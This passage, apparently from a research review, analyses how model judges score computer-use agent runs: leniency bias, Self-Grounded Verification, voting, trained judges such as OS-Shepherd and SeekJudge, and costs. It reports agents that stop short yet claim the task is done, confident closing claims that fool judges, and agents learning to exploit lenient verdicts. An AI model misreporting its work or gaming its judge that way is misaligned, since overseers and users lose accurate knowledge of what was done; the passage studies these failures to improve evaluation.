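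The same is true of WebVoyager's evaluator. On the in-house runs, it accepted 45% of failures and rejected 24% of successes. With those error rates, no mix of successful and failed runs would give a kappa above about 0.32, so the mix can't explain the fall from 0.70. The mix does explain most of the further fall to 0.13 on the outside set. The evaluator's error rates there would give a kappa of about 0.30 if the same share of runs had succeeded as in the in-house set.

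Raters in different studies also use different evidence. Xue and colleagues' raters used the instruction, the actions and the screenshots, the same evidence WebJudge gets. The raters for CUAVerifierBench also considered what the agent told the user, and could fail a run because the answer left something out. WebJudge doesn't get the closing answer, so it would miss many such failures. This gap probably matters more for Fara-7B than for most agents. On Online-Mind2Web, the Universal Verifier counted about 0.9 false or unsupported claims per run by Fara-7B and 0.4 by an agent using GPT-5.

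Some of WebJudge's 40% false positive rate also comes from raters changing their minds. They relabeled about 12 runs from success to failure after reading the Universal Verifier's reasons. If WebJudge had accepted all 12, its false positive rate against the original labels would have been about 30%, still well above the 9% in Xue and colleagues' test.

The difficulty of the runs has the clearest effect on accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy was 81.0% on all of OSReward and 39.4% on the hard part, with the same prompt and labelling standard. The hard part has a higher share of failed runs, which lowers the accuracy of a judge that accepts too many runs. If the hard part had the full benchmark's mix of successes and failures, GPT-4o's accuracy on it would have been about 49%. So the mix accounts for about 9 points of the fall, and the harder runs for the other 32.

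Easy tasks may have made it easier for WebVoyager's evaluator to match human raters in 2024. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that only searches Google and opens one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. A run that ends on a page with the answer is probably easier to judge than one that goes through several filters and forms.

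Finally, studies differ in which runs they leave out. If Sun and colleagues had forced a label on the 109 runs they dropped and the best judge had matched half of those labels, its accuracy would have been about 86% instead of 89.7%. Removing such runs is reasonable for comparing judges, because nobody can tell which judge is right from a label they don't trust. But a judge in use has to score them too, so its accuracy will probably be lower than in the test.

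### Judges and agents from the same developer

A judge might favour an agent built on a related model. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that language models can prefer their own output, but argue that WebJudge is less prone to this bias because it mainly judges screenshots, which a model did not generate.

Their results allow a rough check. WebJudge ran on OpenAI models, and they tested it on both OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7. The table shows how far WebJudge's success rate for each agent was above or below the human one:

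| WebJudge's model | Operator | Claude Computer Use 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +10.5 points | +3.4 points |
| o4-mini | −3.0 points | −9.0 points |

With either model, WebJudge favoured Operator by six or seven points. With 300 tasks per agent, that difference is only about twice what chance would typically produce, and the two agents also differ in other ways, such as the length of their runs. This is weak evidence of bias, but a good reason to report a judge's error rates separately for each agent, because a single average could hide a bias that changes which agent scores higher.

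### When the human labels are wrong

Human labels contain mistakes even when people label carefully. When senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates for the hard part of OSReward, they found that 18 (about 5%) had the wrong label. The expert review of AgentRewardBench described earlier also found at least one clear mistake.

Wrong labels can make a judge look worse or better than it is. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to them, a judge that matches 89.7% of the labels is right about 94% of the time. But when the judge and the raters make the same mistakes, such as wrong guesses about hidden state, the judge's score is higher than its true accuracy.

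Programmatic checkers, an alternative to human raters as the reference, also make errors. Lù and colleagues compared the official scripts of their five benchmarks with the experts' labels. The scripts had a precision of 83.8%, higher than any judge in that study, but they recognised only 55.9% of the real successes. If the scripts were the reference, a judge would be penalised for correctly accepting the successes that the scripts missed.

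Sun and colleagues found that their best judges disagreed with existing desktop benchmarks' scripts on roughly a quarter of runs, and they suggest that the judges' true accuracy is somewhat higher than this agreement rate. Wan and colleagues tested this directly in *SeekJudge* by having people re-check, blind, 71 runs on which a judge and a programmatic checker disagreed. The people sided with the judge more often than with the checker.

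That result supports Sun and colleagues' interpretation, but it covers only disputed runs, so it can't reveal errors that the judge and the checker share. Raters who see only a recording of the run may also side with the judge because they make the same guess about state the recording doesn't show. A partial remedy is to let raters inspect the website itself, as AgentRewardBench's could, or open the agent's files in a saved copy of the virtual machine.

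## Why judges accept failed runs that look finished

Model judges err mostly by accepting failed runs. Many of these runs are false successes, in which the agent stopped short, entered a wrong value or never submitted a form, and then reported that the task was done. The judge's mistake in accepting such a run is called a false positive.

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha et al., 2025) describes a typical case from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks on emulated websites. The user wanted to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searched for the product, clicked the first result, put it in the cart and stopped. It hadn't compared prices, so it couldn't know whether the item was the cheapest, and it hadn't checked out.

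The judges received the instruction, the screenshots and the actions, along with a prompt not to assume beforehand that the agent's work was right or wrong. Judges that reasoned step by step before giving a verdict still accepted the run, and justified the agent's choices in their reasoning. Both flaws were visible in the list of actions, which contained no sorting and no checkout. The judges apparently considered the agent's actions without checking for missing steps.

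### The direction of the errors

Sun and colleagues used a strong vision-language model to sort the wrong verdicts from their OSReward tests into six categories, and people checked the results.

| Judge's mistake | Category | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a failure | Task incomplete | The agent stopped short of the goal, typically while claiming to have reached it |
| Accepted a failure | Wrong action | The agent acted on the wrong thing, but the record looked plausible |
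| Accepted a failure | Error suppressed | Something went wrong midway and left no trace in the last screenshots or the closing message |
| Rejected a success | Strict on path | The agent reached the goal by an unexpected route |
| Rejected a success | Strict on deviation | The agent made detours, which the judge took for failure |
| Rejected a success | Ambiguous completion | The final screen didn't visibly confirm the success |

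In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, so the other two kinds of wrong acceptance made up about 8% of errors. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one.

The leniency bias is widespread, with 23 of the 27 judges accepting failures at a higher rate than they rejected successes. Sun and colleagues also report that accepting an incomplete task was every judge's most common error, at no less than 48% of its mistakes, but this probably refers only to the seven judges in the breakdown they chart. It can't be true of all 27, because the published rates for GPT-5.2 imply about 45 wrong acceptances and 119 wrong rejections, so acceptances of every kind were only about 27% of its errors. The three-to-one ratio may come from the same seven judges, because the rates for all 27 imply more than four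 to one.

Some judges accepted nearly all of the 198 failed runs in the hard part of the benchmark. Qwen3-VL-235B caught 5 of the failures and Qwen3-VL-30B caught 3, while GPT-4o caught 34. Failures in which the agent misread the screen were the hardest to catch, followed by those in which it planned correctly but clicked or typed the wrong thing. Bad plans were easier to catch. Windows runs were the hardest to judge and phone runs the easiest.

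Sun and colleagues' published examples show how a failed run can look finished:

| Task | What went wrong | What made it look finished |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a recently popular documentary | The film visibly dated from 2017 | The agent presented it as recent |
| Run the command "git status" | The command never appeared in the terminal | The agent's account said otherwise |
| Look up Nvidia's beta, a measure of how much its share price moves with the market | The agent misread the value and the period it covered | It had reached the right page |
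| Calculate a result in a spreadsheet | The result was zero, although the data weren't | The formula looked plausible and the file was saved |
| Insert an image into a technical drawing | The insertion failed repeatedly | The final save worked |

The same bias appeared in a comparison of eight judges with OSWorld's programmatic checkers, where 88% of the judges' errors were acceptances of failed runs. An agent trained on such verdicts can learn to exploit the bias, as a later section describes.

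### Believing the agent's account

Sun and colleagues attribute these errors to judges relying on the agent's account of events. Removing the reasoning and action text flipped far more verdicts than changing the screenshots did, and a judge that depends heavily on the text is easy to fool with a confident closing claim. The "git status" run fits this explanation well, since the terminal output contradicted the agent's account and several judges accepted the account anyway. Text on a web page can also influence a judge, because the judge reads it as part of the screenshot.

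However, the experiment shows only that verdicts depend on the text, not that the agent's claims cause the wrong acceptances. Sun and colleagues don't report whether removing the text made the judges less lenient.

Andrade and colleagues come closer to a direct test. Their judges saw the screenshots and actions, but not the agent's reasoning at each step. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's smaller and faster model of that generation, still accepted 53% of the failed web runs. So a judge can be very lenient even without a persuasive account to mislead it. But the test didn't remove the claim of success entirely, because the record still ended with the agent's "stop" action. That action shows the judge that the agent considered the task complete, and it contains the answer if the user asked a question.

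The reference labels in this test come from programmatic checkers, so checker errors could account for some of the 53%. If a script wrongly fails a good run, a judge that correctly accepts it looks lenient. Andrade and colleagues reduced this problem by repairing the VisualWebArena scripts, which raised the share of human-identified successes they recognised from 58% to 92%. Judges show the same bias when compared with OSReward's human labels, so faulty scripts can't be the main cause.

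### Misreading the screen

Some wrong acceptances are simple vision mistakes. In one of Andrade and colleagues' examples, the agent miscounted the objects in a picture and the judge made the same mistake. In another, the judge noticed that the agent had never submitted a required comment, but missed that the agent had miscounted the red keys in an image and put the comment in the wrong place. To notice the wrong place, the judge would have had to see which small button the agent had clicked.

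Poor vision alone doesn't explain why judges mostly err by accepting failed runs. A judge that misreads screens at random should also reject many successful ones. Its errors would lean toward acceptance only if it tended to say "success" when it couldn't tell.

*GridWM-Judge*, a test of 13 vision-language models on runs in simple grid worlds, found that weaker models gave nearly the same verdict whatever happened in the run. Stronger models followed what changed from one image to the next, but harmless edits to the wording or the order of the images could alter their verdicts. Grid worlds are much simpler than a desktop, but the two Qwen3-VL judges that accepted almost every run on the hard part of OSReward behaved much like the weaker models.

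Qwen3-VL-235B read details well enough when it only had to write Nam and colleagues' catalogue, so its leniency as a judge probably doesn't come only from failing to see details.

### Evidence missing from the record

Sometimes the screenshots don't show whether the task succeeded, so the judge has to guess. In Sun and colleagues' test on OSWorld, the wrong acceptances were concentrated in long runs and in programs whose results are hard to verify from screenshots.

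But missing evidence can lead a judge either to accept a failed run or to reject a successful one. On GUI-RewardBench, where most results were hidden in files or settings, two of the judges without tools treated missing evidence as a reason to reject, and they rejected successes far more often than they accepted failures. The verdict in such cases must depend on something else, such as the judge's model or prompt.

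Andrade and colleagues also found that judges did better on long runs, the opposite of Sun and colleagues' result. Averaged over three models, their judges accepted 59% of the failed OSWorld runs of at most 10 steps, but only 11% of those over 30 steps. They explain that their desktop agent had usually gone visibly off course in long runs, opening irrelevant programs or deleting files. Only 2% of the runs over 30 steps succeeded. Their judges also saw the whole run, not just the last five screenshots. A long run in which a stronger agent gets one small detail wrong would be much harder to judge, and neither study tested such runs separately.

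In many false successes, the record contains evidence of the failure. The shopping run's record clearly showed that the agent never checked out, and the spreadsheet visibly contained a zero.

### Agreeing with whatever is in view

Andrade and colleagues propose a more general cause, which they call agreement bias. An earlier abstract of *Let's Think in Two Steps* describes it as a strong tendency to favour information in the context window. The run fills most of a judge's context window. If the judge takes the run as a guide to how the task should go, it will find the run reasonable and argue for accepting it.

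They tried many ways of removing the bias:

- They used 28 ways of asking for the verdict, with reworded or reordered labels, number scales and an "uncertain" option. The judges still mostly chose the top of the scale and rarely said they were uncertain.
- They added a "partial success" label, which counts as a failure. The false positive rate on web tasks fell from 64% to 53%, so a plain choice between success and failure makes the bias worse.
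- They asked for a score from 1 to 10. Before any correction, 74% of the scores fell in the top bracket, although only 47% of the runs had succeeded.
- They took the most common of eight verdicts on each run. This barely changed anything, because a single verdict on a failed web run was right only about half the time.
- They let the judge search the web, which didn't help either.

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted somewhat fewer failed runs with extended reasoning switched on. The share fell from 53% to 45% for web runs and from 37% to 27% for desktop runs.

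The bias appeared even when the judge and the agent came from different companies, so it isn't a preference for runs by a related model. It was worse when the agent was stronger than the judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 72% of the failed runs by an agent built on the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the newer model accepted 37% when the roles were reversed. A stronger agent's failures probably look more like successes, so a judge that works well today may become too lenient as agents improve.

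Andrade and colleagues suspect the cause is how developers train these models. Training on human ratings, for example, may teach a model to confuse what is true with what pleases the rater. They didn't test this.

### Deciding what success looks like first

Their remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, makes the model think about the task before it sees what the agent did. An ordinary judge $M$ gives its verdict $v$ from the instruction $q$ and the trajectory $\tau$ together, so $v = M(q, \tau)$. Self-Grounded Verification uses two separate calls:

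$$k = M(q, s_0), \qquad v = M(q, \tau, k)$$

In the first call, the model gets only the instruction and the first screenshot $s_0$, and writes a general description $k$ of how people usually accomplish such a task. In the second, it gets the whole run and $k$, and gives a verdict. The prompt includes a warning that $k$ may contain irrelevant points, so the judge shouldn't treat it as a strict checklist.

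For the shopping task, a description of how people usually find the cheapest item would include sorting or comparing prices. With this method, the judge detected that the agent had done neither and rejected the run.

The table shows the effect on three models. The rates come from Andrade and colleagues' results for VisualWebArena and OSWorld.

| Judge model | Tasks | False positive rate, ordinary judge | False positive rate, two steps | False negative rate, ordinary judge | False negative rate, two steps |
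|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Web | 69% | 38% | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Desktop | 51% | 31% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Web | 53% | 29% | 10% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Desktop | 37% | 19% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 29% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | Desktop | 14% | 8% | 10% | 10% |

GPT-4.1 Mini gained the most. Across web and desktop tasks combined, the share of failures it caught rose by 25 percentage points, and its accuracy rose by 14. GPT-5 was less lenient to begin with and gained less, but it still accepted noticeably fewer failures than before.

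Another experiment supports the idea that having the run in the context window causes much of the problem. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its description in the same call as the verdict, with the run already in view, its false positive rate on web tasks fell only from 53% to 51%. Splitting the work into two calls, with almost the same prompts, lowered the rate to 33%, and a prompt written specially for the first call lowered it to 29%. Andrade and colleagues think that a model that can already see the run tends to write a description that matches it. Rosset and colleagues separated writing the rubric from scoring the run for a similar reason.

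These results also limit how much of the leniency can be due to poor vision or missing evidence, because almost half of the wrong acceptances disappeared while the model and the record of the run stayed the same.

### The cost in rejected successes

The method makes judges stricter, so they also reject more successful runs, but this is a good trade for most purposes. In 1,000 web runs with a 47% success rate, as in VisualWebArena, the method would make Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly accept about 130 fewer failed runs and wrongly reject about 30 more successful ones.

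Whether some of the extra rejections are errors depends on the definition of success. If a user asks for the cheapest product and the agent buys the first search result, the script passes the run if that item happens to be the cheapest. The two-step judge rejects it because the agent never checked the price. A lucky guess would also fail under OSReward's labelling rules, so a false negative on VisualWebArena might be a correct verdict under those rules.

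Other rejections are plain mistakes. In one task, the user would have accepted an answer for either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge insisted on the cheapest option across both states. The agent had already completed the task correctly, but it tried to satisfy the judge, couldn't get back to the Ohio results and ran out of steps.

That example comes from a test in which the judge supervised agents during their runs. On web tasks, the judge reviewed the run whenever the agent tried to stop, and could send it back to work with feedback. On desktop tasks, it checked every five steps. On a robot task, where an arm had to put a hook into a base and hang a wrench on it, the judge checked every 20 time steps whether the arm should replan its next movements. For this task, the judge used its first call to predict how the scene should look at that moment and its second to compare the prediction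 with the camera image.

| Tasks | Success rate without a judge | With an ordinary judge | With the two-step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web (VisualWebArena) | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| Desktop (OSWorld) | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Robot | 24% | 16% | 32% |

The ordinary judge hardly helped because it accepted about half of the failures, which gave the agent no reason to correct them. The web result is the most convincing. The robot figures come from 50 attempts each, so the difference between 24% and 32% is only four attempts and could easily be due to chance.

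In live use, the extra rejections did little harm. The two-step judge wrongly rejected a completed run in 7.4% of tasks, but the agent still completed nearly all of them, and only 0.8% of tasks changed from success to failure. But on web tasks, the agent and the two-step judge together used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times with the ordinary judge.

If a developer uses the verdicts to pick runs for training data, however, a wrongly rejected run is simply lost.

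### Judges that reject too much

A few judges have the opposite bias. Sun and colleagues gave all their judges the same prompt and the same evidence, yet their error rates differ widely:

| Judge | False positive rate, all runs | False negative rate, all runs | False positive rate, hard runs | False negative rate, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 27% | 23% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 19% | 35% | 52% |
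| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 9% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 3% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54% | 0.2% | 98% | 1% |

Leniency is common among current models, but judging from screenshots does not make it unavoidable. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o come from the same company, yet one is strict and the other very lenient.

A strict judge can still be inaccurate, though. On the hard runs, GPT-5.2 rejected 77% of the failures but also 70% of the successes, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. Claude Opus 4.8 made far fewer mistakes overall and was about equally likely to err in either direction.

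The underlying model may also explain part of the Universal Verifier's low false positive rate. Rosset and colleagues built it on GPT-5.2, and it rejected successes about as often as GPT-5.2 did on its own in Sun and colleagues' test. But the judge's design matters too, because the other two judges Rosset and colleagues tested still performed worse when they used GPT-5.2.

Developers who have labelled runs can make a lenient judge stricter. Andrade and colleagues took eight verdicts on each run and used 605 labelled runs to decide how many "success" verdicts a run needed to pass. The judge then caught 68% of the failures instead of 41%, but it also rejected 23% of the successes instead of 8%. Self-Grounded Verification did better without labels, catching 71% of the failures and rejecting 16% of the successes. Training a judge on suitable examples can also reduce leniency, as the next section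 explains.

### Asking for proof that the task is done

The judges' main error is accepting incomplete tasks, so an obvious remedy is to tell them to look for explicit proof of completion. Sun and colleagues think this might help more than combining several judges, but leave testing it to future work.

The study's prompt already contains a milder version, which warns that the action history may wrongly claim success and that listed actions may not have taken effect. All 27 judges received this warning, and most were lenient anyway. The study didn't test the same judges without it, so it's unclear whether it helped.

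The Interactive Reward Agent and the Universal Verifier both require evidence, and both accepted few failed runs. But the Interactive Reward Agent can also inspect the computer, and Rosset and colleagues credit their low rate to all of their design choices together, so neither result isolates the effect of requiring evidence. The two judges also rejected roughly a fifth to a third of the successful runs, probably in part because they require evidence that a successful run doesn't always leave.

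## Choosing, combining and training judge models

The remedies in the last section change the judge's prompt or the order of its steps, but not the model. A developer whose judge still makes too many mistakes can switch to a stronger model, collect several verdicts on each run, or train a model for the job.

### A stronger model

Rosset and colleagues upgraded two older judges to GPT-5.2 and changed nothing else. The table compares each version with the two sets of human labels in CUAVerifierBench.

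| Judge | Model | In-house runs: false positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa | Outside runs: false positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's evaluator | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's evaluator | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |

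The in-house set has about 81 successes and 59 failures. After the upgrade, WebVoyager's evaluator accepted about 21 fewer of these failures but rejected about 16 more successes, so its mistakes fell only from about 46 to 42. WebJudge made more mistakes on this set than before. Both judges improved on the outside runs because most of those had failed, and a stricter judge does better when there are more failures.

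GPT-5.2 was also the strictest of the 27 judges on OSReward, so the upgrade probably introduced that model's bias. Rosset and colleagues show how much the choice of model matters by running their Universal Verifier on seven OpenAI models. This table gives its results on the in-house runs.

| Model | False positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
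| o4-mini | 15% | 25% | 0.59 |
| o3 | 7% | 20% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 5% | 21% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 15% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 28% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 21% | 0.70 |

Kappa rises clearly from GPT-4o to o3 and then stays level. The last five models differ in kappa by no more than the Universal Verifier does between runs with identical prompts. But their false positive rates range from 0% to 17%, so the choice among strong models mainly affects which kind of mistake the judge makes.

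The judge's design mattered at least as much as the model. The Universal Verifier reached a kappa of 0.53 with GPT-4o, while WebVoyager's evaluator reached only 0.43 with the much newer GPT-5.2. The comparison somewhat favours the Universal Verifier, because its designers tuned it on these runs.

### More reasoning and repeated verdicts

Letting a model reason for longer helps weak judges most. In Sun and colleagues' tests, reasoning raised the accuracy of the small Qwen3-VL-8B by 2.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 0.4 points from a higher reasoning setting. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest, a gain of about 14 correct verdicts out of 1,019 that could be chance.

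When a judge reads the same input again, 6% to 9% of its verdicts change, or roughly 60 to 90 of OSReward's 1,019 runs. GPT-5.5 was the most consistent judge. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the inconsistency matters mainly when a developer uses each verdict as a label.

Taking the majority of several verdicts removes some of this noise, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes nearly every time. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), which tests judges on agent runs, a majority of three verdicts took 30.2 seconds per run instead of 10.4 for one verdict and brought no measurable gain. The vote missed 42 runs in which the agent's closing reply made a claim that the record didn't support. None of the three verdicts caught the problem in 32 of those runs, and only one did in the other 10.

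Repeating a judge's final scoring doesn't average out randomness from earlier steps. The Universal Verifier can repeat its final scoring, but it writes the rubric only once. Rosset and colleagues attribute the variation in its kappa, from 0.64 to 0.71, to randomness in writing the rubric.

### Why a vote among different judges gains so little

Suppose three judges are each right on 90% of runs and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

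$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

Sun and colleagues took a vote among the top three judges, each of which is right on about 90% of runs. The vote was about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge, but cost several times as much.

The gain from voting is small because the judges tend to fail on the same runs. Top judges agree with each other at a kappa of about 0.71. For two judges that are each 89.5% accurate, this implies that both are wrong on about 3% of runs, three times as often as if their mistakes were unrelated. A vote among three judges fails whenever any two of them are wrong. Since three judges form three pairs, the vote can fail on up to about 10% of runs, almost as often as one judge alone.

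Sun and colleagues also found that on 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool was right. This figure is a misleading guide to how accurate a better way of combining verdicts could be. A verdict has only two possible values, so whenever two judges disagree, one of them must be right. A pool with one judge that accepts every run and another that rejects every run would score 100% by this measure.

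Real judges can come close to this. Qwen3-VL-30B, the least accurate judge on OSReward, accepted nearly all the successes, and GPT-5.2 rejected 92% of the failures. One or both were right on at least 95% of runs. But choosing the right judge for each run requires knowing whether the run succeeded, which is what the judges were meant to find out.

A majority vote works when most judges are right, but on many of OSReward's hard runs, most judges mark a failure as a success. Adding more lenient judges makes that wrong majority larger.

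Using judges from different companies doesn't solve this problem. On OSReward, judges from the same model family agreed with each other only slightly more (kappa 0.73) than judges from different families (0.71). Sun and colleagues conclude that variety helps only among judges of similar accuracy.

A panel of related judge models can be less varied than it looks. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used four OpenAI models to find the step at which a failed run went wrong. The two GPT-6 judges mostly agreed with each other and tended to pick early steps. GPT-5.5 and o3 picked later steps and more often reported no mistake. A label that combines the judges' answers therefore depends on how many judges of each kind are on the panel.

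Disagreement is still useful for deciding which runs need a second look. *Transect* (2026), a software package for analysing long agent runs, can select a label for review when the judge's stated confidence is below 0.6 or its repeated verdicts agree less than 60% of the time. Agreement doesn't show that a verdict is correct, so this check would miss a confident mistake that every judge shares.

Sun and colleagues suggest weighting verdicts by confidence instead of counting votes, but they didn't test this. Weighting would help only if judges are more confident when they are right. In Anupam and colleagues' small test, GPT-4o's stated confidence rose when it saw only animations, but its agreement with people fell.

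### OS-Shepherd: a small judge trained on agreed labels

A vote has to give a verdict on every run, but someone collecting training data can discard the difficult ones. Sun and colleagues used this to train OS-Shepherd, a pair of open judge models with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters. They trained them in three steps:

1. Several strong judges read each recorded run, with different numbers of screenshots. A run stayed in the data only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. About 85% of the runs passed, which gave about 97,000 training examples. Each example included the written reasoning of a judge that agreed with the label, by default Gemini 3.1 Pro.
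2. The smaller model, which started as Qwen3.5-9B, learned to reproduce the reasoning and the verdict.
3. The team then used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 more difficult runs, mostly false successes. They looked for runs on which the model's default verdict was wrong but some of its repeated verdicts were right. For each run, the model wrote eight answers, which earned 1 point for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format, and 0 for a malformed answer. Training made the better answers more likely.

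The third step needs runs that the model sometimes judges correctly, because otherwise there is no correct verdict to reward.

The table shows the 9-billion-parameter model before and after training, tested on human labels that it had not seen.

| | All runs, before | All runs, after | Hard runs, before | Hard runs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 40% | 14% | 86% | 42% |
| False negative rate | 1% | 13% | 2% | 34% |
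| Accuracy | 76.7% | 86.1% | 39.4% | 60.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.4% | 86.3% | 55.9% | 61.9% |

On the full benchmark, the model became clearly better at telling successes from failures. On the hard runs, accuracy rose by 21 points but balanced accuracy by only 6. Most of that accuracy gain came from the model becoming stricter, which raises accuracy on a set where 70% of the runs failed. Sun and colleagues similarly describe the reinforcement learning step as changing which errors the model makes more than how many.

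The larger model was about as accurate as the smaller one, with 85.6% on all runs and 62.7% on the hard ones. The smaller model caught many more failures than general-purpose Qwen judges on OSWorld and the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, neither of which was in its training data.

### SeekJudge-9B: from 20 scored runs to 11,000

Wan and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter judge, but they began with human labels for only about 20 runs. A person scored each run on SeekJudge's seven scales and classified each step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then repeatedly revised the prompt defining success, comparing DeepSeek-V3.2's judgments with these labels. Claude Code also tuned a second prompt, which covers what questions to ask and when to stop, using GPT-5.5's descriptions of about 1,000 other runs.

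With both prompts fixed, the team ran the full four-agent system on about 11,000 runs, using DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and recorded what each agent read and wrote. From these records they took about 45,000 examples to train Qwen3.5-9B to do all four jobs. Training a smaller model on a larger one's output is called distillation. The training took about 41 hours on eight graphics processors.

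The trained judge, SeekJudge-9B, reached an F1 of 76.6% and a precision of 74% on AgentRewardBench. An untrained Qwen3-VL-8B in the same framework reached an F1 of 61.2% and a precision of only 46%, because it accepted too many failed runs. Some of the gain may come from SeekJudge-9B's newer starting model rather than from training.

In addition to the 20 scored runs, Wan and colleagues used labelled runs from the three benchmarks on which they tested the judge. They used these runs to fit the statistical model that turns the seven scores into a verdict. To check whether this inflated the results, they refitted the model so that it never judged a run used to fit it. F1 changed by less than two points on each benchmark.

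The choice of fitting data matters more when comparing SeekJudge-9B with OS-Shepherd-9B. On the 278 difficult runs of CUAStepBench, SeekJudge-9B had an F1 score of 74.2% and OS-Shepherd-9B had 68.4%. If the statistical model is fitted only on AgentRewardBench, SeekJudge-9B's score falls to 70.1%, and its lead is too small to mean much. OS-Shepherd-9B had higher precision (74% against 69%), so it may be the better choice where accepting failed runs does the most harm.

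### What a judge inherits from its teachers

OS-Shepherd's filter removes mistakes that only one judge makes, which is probably why a model trained on judges' labels can be less lenient than many of those judges. But the filter keeps mistakes the judges share, so if every strong judge accepts a failed run, the run enters the data as a success, and the reinforcement learning step then rewards the model for repeating the mistake.

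Such labels are probably a small share of the data. Two of the best judges are both wrong on roughly 3% of OSReward's runs, and a near-unanimous larger panel should be wrong less often. But even the strongest judges' mistakes are more often accepting a failed run than rejecting a successful one, so the same is probably true of the remaining wrong labels.

The filter also removes runs on which the teachers disagree, so the model gets little training on the kind of run that will be hardest for it to judge. Adding the 3,100 difficult runs made up for some of this, but those runs had also passed the filter.

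A trained judge may also pick up some of its teacher's tendencies. OS-Shepherd-9B learned to imitate Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning, and the two have almost exactly the same false positive rate on the full benchmark. That could be a coincidence, since the labels came from a panel.

No panel filtered SeekJudge-9B's training data, so it could learn any misreading by DeepSeek or Gemini. Its definition of success also came from very few scored runs. Checking its agreement with its teachers can't reveal such errors, so both teams also tested their models on human labels. Where people made those labels from screenshots, the tests would still miss mistakes about anything the screenshots didn't show.

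### What a verdict costs

The strongest judges are cheap compared with human labelling but cost far more than small models. The table gives each judge's errors and the May 2026 list price of judging all 1,019 runs once.

| Judge | Cost | False positive rate, all runs | Balanced accuracy, all runs | False positive rate, hard runs | Balanced accuracy, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86–100 | 11% | 90.0% | 30% | 69.7% |
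| GPT-5.5 | $45 | 12% | 89.8% | 32% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | $20 | 21% | 87.3% | 58% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | $8 | 21% | 86.9% | 56% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | $2.17 | 20% | 87.0% | 54% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | 20% | 88.2% | 56% | 65.2% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 14% | 86.3% | 42% | 61.9% |

Sun and colleagues report the total cost of Opus 4.8 as about $100 in one place and $86.04 in another. Judging a run costs 8 to 10 cents with Opus 4.8, about 4 cents with GPT-5.5 and just over a tenth of a cent with OS-Shepherd-9B. The difference is small for one benchmark but large in training, which can need tens of thousands of verdicts.

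Sun and colleagues report that OS-Shepherd-9B is more accurate than every similarly priced judge on the hard runs, but accuracy favours strict judges there. Gemini 3 Flash costs 66 cents more and has a higher balanced accuracy on both sets. OS-Shepherd-9B's advantage is its low false positive rate, so Gemini 3 Flash may be the better buy where false positives matter less, as in some benchmark scoring.

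These prices are for judges that read each run in one model call. More elaborate judges make many calls. The Universal Verifier made 65 on a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria. Most of those calls scored single screenshots, which a small model can do. Running each of the last steps three times and taking the majority result would add only six calls, because those steps need one call each.

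### Having an agent design the judge

Writing a good judge takes skilled work. One expert spent three weeks on the Universal Verifier, which has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. Rosset and colleagues tested whether Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, could do the same work.

The researchers deleted the judge's prompts, kept its code and gave an agent their general design principles. The agent then repeatedly edited the prompts and tested the judge on the 140 in-house runs. Its goal was to raise kappa without raising the false positive rate, and the system undid any change that broke this rule. A second agent checked that the first wasn't copying answers to the test runs into the prompts.

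The agent's judge levelled off at a kappa of around 0.55 after about a day, while the expert's judge had reached about 0.7. Rosset and colleagues describe this as about 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time, although 0.55 is closer to 80% of 0.7. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds or reworded rules for individual failures, while the expert made larger changes, such as separating trivial faults from critical ones.

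The agent did better when it started from the expert's finished judge, and eventually exceeded the expert's best kappa. Its most useful change was to give the rubric score to the final step. The judge then had to name a specific critical problem before failing a run that had earned at least 95% of the points.

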